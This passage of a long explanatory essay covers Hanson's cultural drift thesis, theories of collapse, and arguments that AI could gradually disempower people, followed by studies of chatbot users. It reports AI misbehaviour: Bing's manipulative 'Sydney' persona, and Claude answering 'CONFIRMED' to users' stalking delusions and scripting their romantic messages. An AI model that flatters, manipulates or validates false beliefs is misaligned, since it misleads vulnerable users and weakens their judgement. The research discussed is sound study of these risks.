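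Hanson acknowledges that he is simply projecting present trends. He cites as a precedent the early Christians, who doubled about this fast for three centuries and took over the Roman Empire. The precedent is less helpful than it looks, because Christianity grew largely by converting people. A culture that spreads by conversion can overtake another without having more children, and much faster than births alone would allow. If that can happen again, fertility alone does not decide which cultures last.

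The overall decline might also stop sooner. People from large families tend to have more children themselves, so their descendants should make up a growing share of each generation. In *How Long Will Population Fall?*, Hanson cites a 2019 paper in *Evolution and Human Behavior* that models this effect. With a heritability of 0.3, world fertility starts to rise again around 2060 and reaches 2.21 children per woman by 2100, compared with 1.82 without heritability. But he also cites a 2022 paper in *Demography*, which argues that transmission from parents to children is not enough to guarantee long-term growth, because the surrounding culture may keep pushing fertility down.

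Hanson finds it suspicious that this selection effect would rescue the world now when it did not rescue Greece or Rome. One of the researchers behind the 2019 paper replied to his post that the question was fair, but that anyone predicting a long decline has to explain how culture could keep outweighing an effect that accumulates with every generation. Neither side has settled the matter. Hanson also argues that even a full recovery in fertility would not fix the underlying problem, because other norms could keep drifting.

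### What would be lost

Hanson himself said at a 2024 conference that the takeover by insular groups is "not existential". He expects several centuries of falling population with very little innovation, followed by a less liberal world that throws away much of what people now value. Such a decline would be terrible, but it would end in recovery. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, a critical post about the talk, collects Hanson's remarks.

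The claim about innovation comes from economic models in which new ideas depend on the number of people looking for them, so if the population keeps shrinking, new ideas stop appearing and living standards stop rising. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* calls this the weakest part of the argument. It notes that Charles Jones, the economist whose paper Hanson relies on, wrote that his results "are not a forecast". It also quotes Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, two founders of the study of cultural evolution, who think that universities and other specialised institutions have made innovation less dependent on population. Boyd said he would worry more if humanity were down to 100,000 people. Hanson replies that Boyd probably does not know the relevant economics.

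The world of 1850 had about as many people as the low point in the table, yet it produced many inventions. This suggests that population size alone will not determine how inventive a society is. Hanson could still be right, because later discoveries may be harder to make, and a shrinking population has fewer young workers to support its old people. But he accepts that sufficiently capable AI could do the work of the missing people.

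Repeated decline is the more worrying possibility. Hanson expects the successors of today's culture to grow rich and peaceful, merge into a world culture of their own, and drift in turn. In October 2026, he wrote that unless people find new ways to drive adaptation, "our civilizations may keep falling and rising indefinitely". This cycle could count as an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's later scheme, described earlier, even though no single fall would, because the scheme includes civilizations that collapse repeatedly without ever reaching technological maturity.

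For that to happen, every civilization in the series would have to fail to solve the problem. If each had even a 10 percent chance of solving it, the chance that at least one of the next twenty would succeed would be about 88 percent (1 − 0.9²⁰). Hanson would need to show that each new attempt is nearly hopeless, and his search for remedies suggests that he does not believe this.

### Adaptive for whom?

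A culture is adaptive in Hanson's sense if it helps its members survive and leave descendants. Such a culture can still make them miserable. Some of his readers think low fertility is good news for this reason. One commenter on *Turn The Ship Or Leave on Lifeboats* called it a miracle that people have smaller families once exposed to modern life, and was glad not to live in a world of twenty billion.

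Hanson answers in *Our Big Oops* that lineages that don't reproduce die out, so anyone who wants to achieve something through distant descendants needs to have some. That is correct, but it applies only to people with that goal. Someone who mainly wants people to live well may accept a smaller population. Values also don't have to pass from parent to child. Benedictine monks have taken vows of celibacy for nearly 1,500 years, and their order survives by recruiting people born outside it. The whole world could not live that way, since someone has to have children, but a culture with few children can last for a very long time if it attracts enough outsiders.

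*Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* raises a different objection. Hanson asks his audience to look at culture from the outside, as an evolutionary process, but from that perspective the Amish replacing a liberal culture is ordinary selection. The harms he lists, such as the loss of liberal norms, are harms only to someone who already holds those norms. The critic wonders why Hanson needs the theory of cultural evolution when he could simply say that illiberal groups are having more children and that this is bad.

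Hanson replied that this is the idea. He argued that people value things about their culture that a very different successor would discard, and that Romans who liked Roman culture should have wanted to prevent its replacement by Christian culture. The outside view, in his view, is meant to make people notice the threat. This position is reasonable, but it concedes the main point, which is that the theory may predict which cultures will disappear but does not show whether their disappearance would be a loss.

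The objection does not refute the whole argument, though. A culture whose norms have drifted may become worse at getting what its own members want. If people hope to have two children but keep ending up with one, or want affordable medical care but keep supporting rules that make it more expensive, they have reason to complain without comparing themselves to the Amish. A centuries-long economic decline would also be hard on people of any culture who lived through it. Hanson would have a stronger case if he measured drift by failures like these. A related criticism, in an article on Mises Wire, is that he never thoroughly defines cultural decline.

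### Steering a culture on purpose

Hanson's latest full set of remedies is in *The End Of Culture* (July 2026). He sets aside two options as terrible or infeasible, which are to collapse society back into the harsh conditions of earlier centuries and to break the world up into many insular units. He would now replace accidental selection with deliberate steering, which would take three large changes:

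- People would have to learn how to track and manage cultural change, perhaps by practising on companies, whose cultures also tend to decay.
- They would need governments that are better at achieving the goals they are given. Hanson suggests for-profit government or futarchy, his proposal that voters choose the goals and betting markets pick the policies most likely to reach them.
- They would have to value adaptation, or else some achievement that a collapse would delay, such as a million people living in space.

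Hanson considers the last of these the hardest. As an example, he describes markets that estimate the future adaptive success of small groups. Leaders would be rewarded if their group's estimate rose and dismissed if it fell. A leader rewarded this way might well close secondary schools for girls, since women with more schooling tend to have fewer children. Hanson could add education to the goals, but someone would then have to decide what else to include, which again raises the question of who may call a change a loss.

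This remedy is also in tension with his diagnosis. If the problem is that too few cultures are trying too few things, a powerful government that steers everybody towards one target could make it worse. Small groups with separate leaders would avoid this, but he says fragmentation is hard to achieve.

*Considerations on Cultural Drift* describes obstacles to nearly every solution. The children of small experimental communities drift back into the mainstream unless the community is very insular, and most people dislike insular communities and call them cults. Governments that tried to engineer their national cultures mostly failed, sometimes with terrible results. Hanson's favourite alternative is to let capitalism run more of life, including child-rearing and government, because, he argues, firms still face real selection. Respondents to a poll he describes in *3 Levels of Culture Fixes* rated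 this option and a fragmented world as the best two, but *The End Of Culture* concedes that most people hate the capitalist option. By July 2026, in *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, he was "a bit more optimistic" because people might let markets shape AI systems more freely than human lives.

### Did past civilizations rot?

Hanson also appeals to history. *Turn The Ship Or Leave on Lifeboats* observes that almost all past civilizations fell, and claims that internal decay contributed a lot to most of those falls, even where invaders or bad weather were the immediate cause. In *Civs Rot*, he tries to infer this from a general pattern. A region starts out poor, divided and stable. It becomes rich, unified and rising, then rich, unified and falling, and finally poor, divided and stable again. Between the second and third stages, wealth and unity are unchanged but growth has turned into decline,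 so Hanson reasons that something else must have changed, which he calls culture.

The post uses "culture" as a label for any cause of decline it has not measured. Exhausted soil, a drier climate, a depleted silver mine or a stronger neighbour would each produce the same four stages. The post examines no particular civilization, so it gives no reason to attribute decline to norms rather than to any of these.

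In the eighteenth century, Edward Gibbon blamed the fall of Rome partly on the loss of civic virtue, and Oswald Spengler's *Decline of the West* later applied a similar idea to modern Europe. According to *Mapping out collapse research*, researchers now regard this view as discredited because it is too simple and often treats some cultures as inherently more valuable than others. The dates also fit poorly, since the most notorious Roman excesses, those of Caligula and Nero, took place some four hundred years before the last western emperor lost his throne.

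In *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988), the anthropologist Joseph Tainter gave the classic criticism of explanations such as decadence, lost vigour and the old age of a civilization, which he called "mystical". He had three objections. First, they treat a society as an organism that must grow old, though nobody has found anything in a society that ages as a body does. Second, they depend on value judgements, since calling a society "decadent" mostly expresses the writer's disapproval. Third, they appeal to things that nobody can observe separately from the outcome. For example, a historian who infers from Rome's fall that it had lost its vigour cannot then use that loss to explain the fall.

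Tainter's own explanation is economic. Societies solve problems by becoming more complex, which means adding officials, specialists, soldiers and rules. The first additions bring large benefits. An early irrigation canal may double a valley's harvest, but the tenth canal waters poor land and needs another layer of administrators to run it. Eventually each addition takes more resources and brings less benefit, leaving the society with little in reserve when a drought or an invasion comes. Collapse, which Tainter defines as a rapid and substantial loss of complexity, may even be a sensible choice for people who pay heavy taxes and get little in return.

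Rome's conquests paid for themselves while it had rich neighbours to plunder. Once expansion stopped, the empire had to pay for its army and administration out of each year's harvests. Emperors reduced the silver in the coinage and raised taxes, and some peasants abandoned their land. All of this could happen without Romans becoming worse people. Hanson lists excessive legal complexity as a possible symptom of cultural drift, but on Tainter's account it could arise even if every new law was a reasonable response to a real problem.

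Tainter's theory also has a weakness, because marginal returns on complexity are hard to measure in an ancient state. If the only evidence that returns had declined is the collapse itself, then explaining the collapse by declining returns is circular, which is the mistake Tainter criticised. But historians can check the theory against the traces left by taxes, coins and abandoned fields.

In *Goliath's Curse* (2025), Luke Kemp, who co-wrote *Democratising Risk*, attributes collapse mainly to inequality. He uses "Goliath" for a society built on hierarchies in which a few people dominate the rest and control their labour and resources. As the powerful take more, they fight one another for position, corruption spreads, and ordinary people grow poorer and have less reason to defend the state. Disease, war or a change in climate can then destroy a society that might once have survived it. Kemp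 also argues that many people were better off after a collapse, free of their former taxes and rulers. If he is right, writers who mourn a fallen civilization may be taking the side of its elite.

Other research supports this. LAist's *Climate change has toppled some civilizations but not others* describes a study from the Complexity Science Hub in Vienna, which finds that inequality and political polarization strongly influence whether a society withstands an environmental shock. Daniel Hoyer, a historian who worked on the study, says culture matters because societies need cohesion to carry out reforms. In this account, culture affects how well a society responds to a shock that originates elsewhere. Inequality is partly cultural too, because it depends on norms about how much rulers may take, but it depends so much on who controls the grain and the weapons that it would be misleading to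 call it a mainly cultural cause.

The lifespans of states offer some evidence that they weaken from within. A study by Marten Scheffer and colleagues, reported by Washington State University, found that a state's risk of ending rises steeply over its first two centuries and then levels off. The pattern holds for early American civilizations and Chinese dynasties as well as for Europe. It suggests that problems build up inside states. Hanson, Tainter and Kemp would all expect this, so the pattern doesn't show which of them is right. Decline is also not inevitable once a crisis begins. In *Flattening the Curve*, Hoyer, Bennett and colleagues look for lessons in societies that avoided the worst outcomes.

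Historians do not seem to agree on a mainly cultural cause for any well-studied collapse of a large civilization, which leaves Hanson without a clear precedent. A report from Harvard's Belfer Center lists climate change, mass migration, pandemics and advances in warfare among the five leading causes of collapse. Agreed cases of cultural collapse may be missing partly because norms, unlike droughts, leave no traces in lake beds, so the lack of such cases is weaker evidence against cultural decay than it first appears.

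The nearest case is much smaller. In 1856, a young Xhosa woman in southern Africa named Nongqawuse prophesied that the dead would return and drive out the British if her people killed their cattle and stopped planting. Many obeyed. They slaughtered an estimated 400,000 cattle, and about 40,000 people starved. Belief in the prophecy was the immediate cause of the disaster, although it spread among people who had already lost land in a series of colonial wars and whose herds were dying of an imported lung disease. The belief also took hold within months, which makes it a poor model for norms that drift over centuries. The Xhosa lost most of their remaining independence, but they survived, and millions speak their language today.

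## Could AI displace people from culture and leave them without influence?

Harmful beliefs usually spread through people, so they tend to spread less when they ruin the people who hold them. Belief in the prophecy that led the Xhosa to kill their cattle did not last long after the famine it caused. If AI systems wrote, chose and passed on much of a culture, a harmful belief might keep spreading whatever happened to the people who held it.

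That worry is part of a larger argument about gradual disempowerment, which also covers the economy and states. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose influence simply because machines become cheaper or better than them at almost everything that firms, governments and audiences now rely on people to do. This could happen without any AI system plotting against humanity.

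### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues begin by claiming that large institutions, though not necessarily just, serve people fairly well at present, in that economies mostly produce things people want and governments provide much of what citizens need. People keep institutions serving them partly on purpose, by voting and choosing what to buy. But institutions also depend on human work and thought, which gives the people in charge a reason to look after others even if they don't care about them. A factory owner loses money when his workers are ill. A dictator needs soldiers who will obey him, and Nicolae Ceaușescu lost power in Romania in December 1989 after the army went over to the protesters.

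AI could remove this dependence. If machines do the work, the owner can ignore the health of the people who used to do it. If most tax revenue comes from the profits of AI companies, a government can neglect its citizens without becoming poorer. A firm that stays loyal to its human managers may lose customers to a competitor that replaces them with AI. So people could lose their influence even if hardly anyone wanted that.

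Oil states offer a partial comparison. Saudi Arabia's rulers have long paid for their government largely by selling oil, and their subjects cannot vote them out. But Norway was already a democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it has remained one. Citizens can evidently keep their influence over a state that depends less on their taxes, at least if they start with strong institutions. Norway still needed its people to teach, build and police the country, though. No state has ever been able to do without nearly all of its people, so no historical case fully tests the argument.

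### Who makes, chooses and passes on culture

Until recently, people created, chose and shared nearly all culture themselves. For example, someone wrote a song, a radio producer picked it, and listeners sang it to their friends. Printing presses and broadcasters let songs travel further, but people still had to write them and like them. *Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026) describes how AI could take over each part of this process.

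AI systems can already produce stories, images and music very cheaply and tailor them to one person's taste. Human writers and musicians might continue, but they would have smaller audiences and find it harder to earn a living. Recommendation algorithms also determine much of what people see. If people leave more of these choices to AI, they will still enjoy songs and stories but have less say in which ones become popular.

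The third change concerns conversation, which is how people pass on many of their values. A child learns what is fair by arguing with her brother, and an adult may drop a bad idea after seeing a friend's disappointment. Sahoo thinks the most profound change would come from AI companions, tutors, therapists and debating partners replacing people in these conversations. Unlike a friend, a chatbot doesn't have to live with the consequences of a bad idea it shares.

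Harmful ideas tend to die out with the communities that hold them, but together these changes could weaken that old safeguard. AI systems that learn from one another's output can keep an idea in circulation without a thriving community. They can also produce and test new variants much faster than people can learn to distrust them, as people learned over some years to distrust email scams. Hanson already thinks selection on norms is too weak, and this would weaken it further.

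The safeguard would not disappear at once, because companies that depend on human customers have some reason to keep them alive and solvent. That incentive may be weak, since the tobacco industry prospered for decades while its product killed a large share of its buyers. But an idea that ruined nearly everyone would ruin the companies too, unless the economy no longer depended on what people spend. The full cultural danger could therefore arise only after much of the economic change had happened.

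Sahoo's main example is "Sydney", a volatile and manipulative persona that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users tried to bring it out, journalists wrote about it, and later models could learn from their articles. According to Sahoo, researchers then found it easy to prompt other companies' models into similar behaviour. He calls this a small case of AI spreading a cultural strain by itself. But people did much of the spreading, because they found Sydney fascinating, and Microsoft soon restricted the chatbot. The case shows that a pattern can pass from one model to another through published text, but it doesn't show that people have lost control of what spreads.

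### Losses that reinforce one another

If people lost influence in only one of these areas, they could use the others to win it back. Voters could tax AI companies, for example, or customers could boycott them. Kulveit and colleagues think these remedies may fail because each loss makes the others harder to resist.

Suppose AI has replaced half the office workers in a country and voters want a law that reserves some jobs for people. The AI companies now pay a large part of the country's taxes, so ministers listen when the companies threaten to move abroad. The companies also pay for advertising against the law, and many voters ask an AI assistant how the law would affect prices. The law fails, more people lose their jobs, and the next proposal has fewer donors and union members behind it.

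*Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches*, a follow-up post, describes researchers who accept the economic part of this argument but "bounce off" its implications for states and culture. They may turn to a detail instead, such as whether machines will ever give better massages than people. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI, points to a less visible way people could lose influence. Teams of people and AI might outperform people working alone but produce work that expresses values the people would not have chosen by themselves.

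Sahoo goes further and calls culture the entry point of the whole process, since people use the values they learn from it to govern everything else. This seems too strong, because a firm can replace its accountants with cheaper software before anyone's values have changed. Culture may matter more later, when people decide whether to object to such changes. Sahoo also says recommendation algorithms have already radicalised politics and shifted elections, but researchers still disagree about how much of this the algorithms caused.

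### When would the loss become irreversible?

Kulveit and colleagues call the eventual loss "effectively irreversible", but they leave open where the tipping points are. This is a serious gap, because the chance of reversal largely determines whether such a loss is an existential catastrophe.

Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, proposes a threshold below which governments would not rebuild their human capacity to make decisions. ("AGI" means artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at most mental work.) In Sahoo's account, AI systems that compete for attention worsen policy myopia, the tendency to attend to visible crises and neglect slower dangers. A ministry keeps moving its analysts from prevention to the latest emergency, and those who wanted to do long-term work leave. Human deliberation then looks slow and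 expensive, so the ministry hands more decisions to AI and its staff get less practice. Below the threshold, rebuilding human capacity would mean paying trainees to do badly what a machine already does well, and no ministry with a tight budget will choose that. The values that officials built into the system years earlier then stay in force, even if the public's values have changed.

In Sahoo's simulation, the threshold is 15 to 20 years away if nobody acts, and 25 to 35 years away if people only gain better ways to contest decisions and protect some attention for serious problems. These figures are not a forecast for any real government.

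The threshold is also less final than he suggests, because societies sometimes recover a neglected ability at great expense. The United States Army grew from fewer than 200,000 soldiers in 1939 to more than eight million in 1945. This was possible because Americans saw the need and still controlled the taxes, factories and people involved. A better candidate for the irreversible step is therefore the point at which people can no longer withhold anything their government needs. Until then, those who notice the problem can bargain with their work, taxes or obedience, even if they have forgotten a great deal. Once the government needs none of these and has machines to police the streets, noticing the problem is not enough to regain influence.

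Delegation alone does not disempower anyone. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that handing decisions to AI could be very good if the AI reliably served human interests, since people are often selfish and incompetent. It adds that delegation could even give people more effective control over their situation. A patient who lets a surgeon operate has not lost control of her life, because she can refuse the next operation. The objection is sound as long as people keep a similar power to refuse.

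Some people might also keep their influence while everyone else lost theirs. A commenter on *Gradual Disempowerment* at the discussion site LessWrong thinks the concentration of power in a few people, or in AI systems with bad goals, is more likely than the disempowerment of everybody. The difference might be small for most people, but it matters a lot to someone trying to prevent disempowerment, because a small group that gains power has an interest in keeping the process going.

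### Kasirzadeh's route to collapse

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, also describes a slow process, but hers ends in sudden collapse. She contrasts decisive risk, in which a superintelligent system causes one overwhelming disaster, with accumulative risk, in which many lesser AI harms make society less able to recover, until an event it could once have survived destroys it.

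Her illustration is set in 2040. She calls it the "perfect storm MISTER", after the initials of its harms:

- **Manipulation:** AI assistants adapt their persuasion to each person, and false material fills public debate.
- **Insecurity:** criminals attack networks through household devices, small laboratories use AI to design pathogens, and people can no longer tell whether a message from a friend is genuine.
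- **Surveillance and erosion of Trust:** governments watch their citizens so closely that people change how they behave.
- **Economic destabilization:** automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 percent own more than 70 percent of the world's wealth.
- **Rights infringement:** constant monitoring discourages dissent, and AI profiling singles people out unfairly.

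These harms make one another worse. Citizens resist surveillance, so governments increase it, which produces more resistance. Someone who has been manipulated once is easier to manipulate again. Two rival economic blocs, led by the United States and China, have built separate technical and financial systems, so governments are less able to help one another.

The trigger is an AI-driven cyberattack on power grids across three continents. The blackouts crash financial markets that were already unstable, and riots follow. Years of disinformation make it hard for people to agree on what has happened or whom to obey. Governments are too busy at home to organise a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. In this scenario, manipulation and distrust mainly weaken the response, while the attack, the pathogens and the job losses don't require any change in people's values.

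Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilizations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, citing COVID-19, which began in one region and soon disrupted the whole world. Connection explains why a crisis would spread, but not why people would never recover, and most economies did recover from the pandemic. To show that the collapse would be existential, she would need to explain why the survivors could not rebuild over the following centuries.

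Gradual disempowerment has nearly the opposite strength and weakness. It can happen without a blackout, a riot or a war. The economy might grow quickly and elections might take place on schedule while people have no more say over their lives than "cattle in an industrial farm", to use Kulveit and colleagues' comparison. This order could last because it works well by its own standards. Some people would prefer a comfortable life under it to a collapse, so whether it is bad is more open to dispute. But the comfort might not last. Kulveit and colleagues think extinction is possible in the end, because people need land, energy and food that a machine economy could use for something else.

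### The pushback both accounts leave out

Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks neither account explains well why people would let either outcome happen. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), he argues that both include only feedback that makes the danger worse. In both, as an AI harm spreads, people become weaker and the harm spreads further, but they never become angry enough to stop it.

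He describes several kinds of feedback that could check the danger. One comes from how people interpret events. If customers believe their bank is failing, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if it was sound before. Similarly, whether AI caused a round of layoffs may matter less than whether the public blames AI for it. A forecast of human powerlessness could prove false because enough people believe it and act to prevent it.

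People also organise against technology, as when English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812 and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Jedlička sees early signs of similar resistance now, including hunger strikes against AI development, attempts to poison training data, and the 2023 Hollywood writers' strike, which won limits on how studios could use AI. He adds that AI threatens highly skilled workers, who may be better at organising than earlier victims of automation.

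Institutions also differ between countries. The European Union has traditionally protected workers and regulated markets, the Chinese Communist Party closely controls the country's companies and public debate, and the United States has relied more on voluntary measures. Jedlička therefore expects AI to spread at different speeds and with different effects, while Kulveit and colleagues describe a disempowerment that is "global and permanent".

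The last check is reactance, the urge to regain a freedom that people feel is threatened. For example, banning a book can make people want it more. An AI system that watches people and tells them what to do might provoke the same urge in many of them at once.

Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which the expectation of very powerful AI causes a social upheaval large enough to redirect AI. (A "technological singularity" is the hypothetical point at which AI progress becomes explosive.) The upheaval could come before the expected breakthrough and prevent it.

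Jedlička's description of both accounts is slightly unfair. Kasirzadeh's diagram of accumulative risk follows a zigzag line, which she says allows for local recoveries, and she leaves open when corrective feedback would stop containing the damage. Kulveit and colleagues also discuss resistance, although mainly to explain why it might fail. But neither account examines in detail when resistance would succeed, so his main point holds. A forecast in which hundreds of millions of people lose their jobs and their say in politics needs to explain how those people would respond.

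### Why resistance might fail

The historical cases offer only limited encouragement. Jedlička admits that machine-breaking often had only a brief effect, and the British government sent thousands of soldiers against the Luddites. Workers won more in later decades through strikes, unions and the vote. Those strikes, like the Hollywood writers' strike, worked because employers still needed the strikers' labor. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to take away this bargaining power. They also expect machines to do more of the work of soldiers and police, and machines will not change sides as the Romanian soldiers did.

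These cases therefore support Jedlička about the early stages and Kulveit and colleagues about the late ones. The outcome depends on whether people object while their work is still needed. Jedlička's skilled workers might, since they would lose a great deal early on, but people who still had good jobs might not join them until they lost theirs.

Differences between countries offer limited protection, because a country that moves slowly and keeps people in charge may fall behind a rival that does not, and then face pressure to catch up. Strict state control of AI also does not guarantee popular influence over it. The Chinese Communist Party, for example, could keep AI under firm human command without giving ordinary citizens any more say.

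Reactance depends on people seeing the loss, and Sahoo's paper on culture argues that they may not. People notice when they cannot find work or when their votes stop mattering, but a change in culture can lead people to approve of it, as Jonas saw. Sahoo concludes that safeguards must be in place beforehand, and he proposes citizens' assemblies with binding power over new kinds of cultural AI. His argument has the same difficulty as Heidegger's, because contentment would count as evidence of harm. Researchers could test it more easily with evidence other than people's present feelings, such as old surveys of what they hoped for, or communities that use little AI.

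Resistance could also weaken, Jedlička says, because people become attached to things that respond to them. He cites a 2026 controlled study by Nozawa and colleagues in which children formed bonds within days with robots that could not speak. The robots gave the children a sense of security while they were apart from their mothers. He says there is no conclusive evidence yet that such bonds replace human ones in the long run. But if many people grew up with an AI that comforted them, some would defend it in politics. Jedlička imagines "AI-loyalists", whose jobs or affections depend on AI, in conflict with "anti-AI radicals" who have lost work or independence.

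The same technology could provoke reactance in one person and create attachment in another. An assistant that nags and monitors people will probably provoke more resistance than one that flatters them. Companies know this and have a commercial reason to build the flattering kind.

Jedlička does not claim to know which side would win. He accepts that events could follow a gradual scenario for years before unrest breaks out, and that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order for decades. He also warns that humanity may not escape a dangerous technology again just because it has before. His paper shows that the gradual scenario is one of several possible paths, but it doesn't specify what conditions would make resistance decisive.

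### Which comes first, disempowerment or poor judgement?

A related dispute in 2026 concerns the order of events. In Sahoo's paper on policy myopia, delegation precedes the loss of judgement. The EA Forum post *I started with a workplace question* fits this order because it treats reliance on AI at work as a possible early, small-scale sign of disempowerment.

Others argue that disempowerment could get far only in a society that had already lost its sound judgement and working institutions, because a society that still had them would notice the danger and stop it. They point to the United States, where the share of adults at the lowest levels of literacy rose from 19 percent in 2017 to 28 percent in 2023. AI chatbots can hardly have caused much of this rise, since ChatGPT appeared only at the end of 2022. They also cite the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, who studied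 1,779 policy questions from 1981 to 2002 and found that ordinary citizens generally lost when they disagreed with economic elites or organised interests.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. Literacy is not the same as judgement, and a change in who lives in a country can lower average literacy even if nobody's reading gets worse. The policy study may show that ordinary Americans had little influence in those two decades, but it does not show that they had more before. The study is perhaps a bigger problem for the first step in Kulveit and colleagues' argument, because institutions that were never very responsive to ordinary people would have less alignment to lose.

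The claim that decline must come first also fails logically. Alexander's imaginary citizens understand that their electric shocks are pointless, and they still cannot stop. Competing firms or states could similarly see that replacing people will end badly for everyone and do it anyway, because the one that holds back loses first. Poor judgement would make disempowerment easier, but people with excellent judgement could suffer it too.

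Both orders could be partly right, since people who already find decisions hard may delegate more and then get worse at them. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to measure people's judgement before they start to rely on AI and again later, which studies of AI users have only begun to do. If delegation causes the decline, the remedy is for people to keep making some decisions while they can still make them well. If the decline came first, that remedy would leave decisions with people and institutions that already make them badly, so schools and the press would need repair as well. The resistance Jedlička expects may then also be weaker than the historical cases suggest.

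### Counting protection as well as harm

Simple arithmetic shows how much depends on resistance. Suppose AI removes 4 of humanity's 100 points of influence in the first decade, and that each decade's loss is a fixed multiple of the one before. If people only become weaker as they lose influence, the multiple might be 1.5. The losses are then 4, 6, 9 and so on, and everything is gone in the seventh decade. Now suppose that strikes, laws and refusals bring the multiple down to 0.8. The losses shrink each time, and their total approaches 4 ÷ (1 − 0.8), or 20 points, without ever passing it. (All these numbers are invented.)

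| | Each decade's loss, as a multiple of the last | Eventual result |
|---|---|---|
| No resistance | 1.5 | People lose all influence in the seventh decade |
| Strong resistance | 0.8 | People never lose more than 20 points |
| Resistance weakened by attachment | 1.1 | People lose all influence in the fourteenth decade |

The first decade is the same in every row, so an analyst who looked only at early losses could not tell which row applied. If she included the ways people give in but left out the ways they resist, she would put every society in the top row, and her estimate would be biased even if everything she wrote about the harm was true. If she relied on resistance and ignored attachment, her estimate would be biased in the opposite direction.

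The bias could also lead to bad policy. A government that saw public hostility to AI only as irrational fear might try to calm it, and so remove one of the few things slowing the losses. Distrust of an AI adviser, for example, would protect people if the adviser had quietly stopped serving them.

Resistance can also reduce one danger while adding to another. The radicals Jedlička imagines might force governments to keep people in charge, making gradual disempowerment less likely. But if some of them attacked the power grid to shut the machines down, they could set off the collapse Kasirzadeh describes.

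## What do studies of AI users show about dependence and judgement?

The effects of using AI partly determine whether people resist a gradual loss of influence or come to like it, and researchers have begun to measure those effects. Their results could matter for existential risk in three ways. AI might harm individual users, for example by making a lonely man withdraw further from his friends. It might weaken collective judgement, so that voters or officials handle a danger worse than they would have without AI. Or it might cause a loss that people can never reverse. Studies have found direct signs of individual harm and indirect signs of weaker judgement, but nobody has tested whether either is irreversible.

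### Handing decisions to a chatbot

*Who's in Charge?* is a study by researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and two of the people who had proposed the theory of gradual disempowerment. They had Claude classify 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025. They call a person disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are false, her value judgements are not really her own, or her actions go against her values. Losing a skill does not count by itself, because someone who can no longer navigate by the stars can still use GPS to get where she wants to go.

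The most common severe problem, found in 0.076 percent of conversations (about one in 1,300), was that the conversation could distort the user's picture of reality. In some of these, Claude replied "CONFIRMED" to users who believed that relatives or intelligence agencies were stalking them. Other users asked Claude whether a partner was abusive and accepted its verdict, or had it write all their messages to someone they were dating and tell them how many hours to wait before sending one. Moderate or severe cases made up about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1 percent of those about software.

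These figures measure only the potential for harm, since someone who asks for help with a message may end up sending exactly what she wanted to say. The researchers therefore also looked for signs of actual harm, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message ("it wasn't me"). They found distorted beliefs in 0.048 percent of conversations and distorted actions in 0.018 percent. They think the true rates are higher, because people rarely return to a chatbot to report regrets. That is plausible, but the classifier also makes mistakes, and five false alarms per 10,000 conversations would be enough to produce the 0.048 percent figure.

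The researchers also classified more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate and severe cases became more common over the year, rising sharply around June 2025. The researchers could not tell why, but users may have grown more willing to discuss their troubles, or different people may have started leaving ratings. If newer models make fewer simple errors, fewer people will leave ratings to complain about them, and personal conversations will make up a larger share of those rated.

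Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Approval was far below average when they had acted on Claude's advice and regretted it, but above average when they had adopted a false belief, presumably because they did not know it was false. Such users would be unlikely to join the resistance that Jedlička expects. Training models on these ratings could make the problem worse. However, the researchers tested one of the models that Anthropic uses to score answers during training, and its scores neither encouraged nor discouraged disempowering answers by much.

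### A trial of chatbots and loneliness

Transcripts cannot show how users would have fared without the chatbot. A randomized trial by researchers at OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology comes closer. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each participant to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to topics of the participant's own choice, personal topics (such as what they were most grateful for) or impersonal topics (such as how historical events shaped modern technology). The researchers registered their questions in advance and paid each participant $100, according to a companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025).

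By the end, participants were slightly less lonely on average and socialized slightly less with other people. Every group used a chatbot, so either change could reflect the season or a holiday. Comparisons between groups are more reliable, and their results were mixed. For the same amount of use, people who spoke to the chatbot were less lonely and less dependent on it than people who typed, but these advantages shrank with heavy use. Personal topics made people slightly lonelier than topics they chose themselves, but also less dependent.

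The heaviest users were lonelier, saw less of other people and depended more on the chatbot. This is the most worrying result and the hardest to interpret, because the researchers did not randomly assign people to heavy or light use. They adjusted for how lonely each person was at the start, but that does not rule out other explanations. For example, a man whose marriage broke down in the second week would have become lonelier and might also have talked to ChatGPT more, even if the chatbot did him no harm.

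The trial also provides little evidence about people who are deeply attached to an AI. Participants used the chatbot for about five minutes a day on average, and more than 70 percent had never used a companion chatbot, one designed for emotional relationships. Other research on companions has produced mixed results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, cites studies that link heavy use to loneliness, others in which chatbots reduced loneliness, and one that found no measurable effect on dependence or social health. It also reports that chatbots built for mental health care can produce small to moderate improvements in depression.

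### Skills, learning and variety

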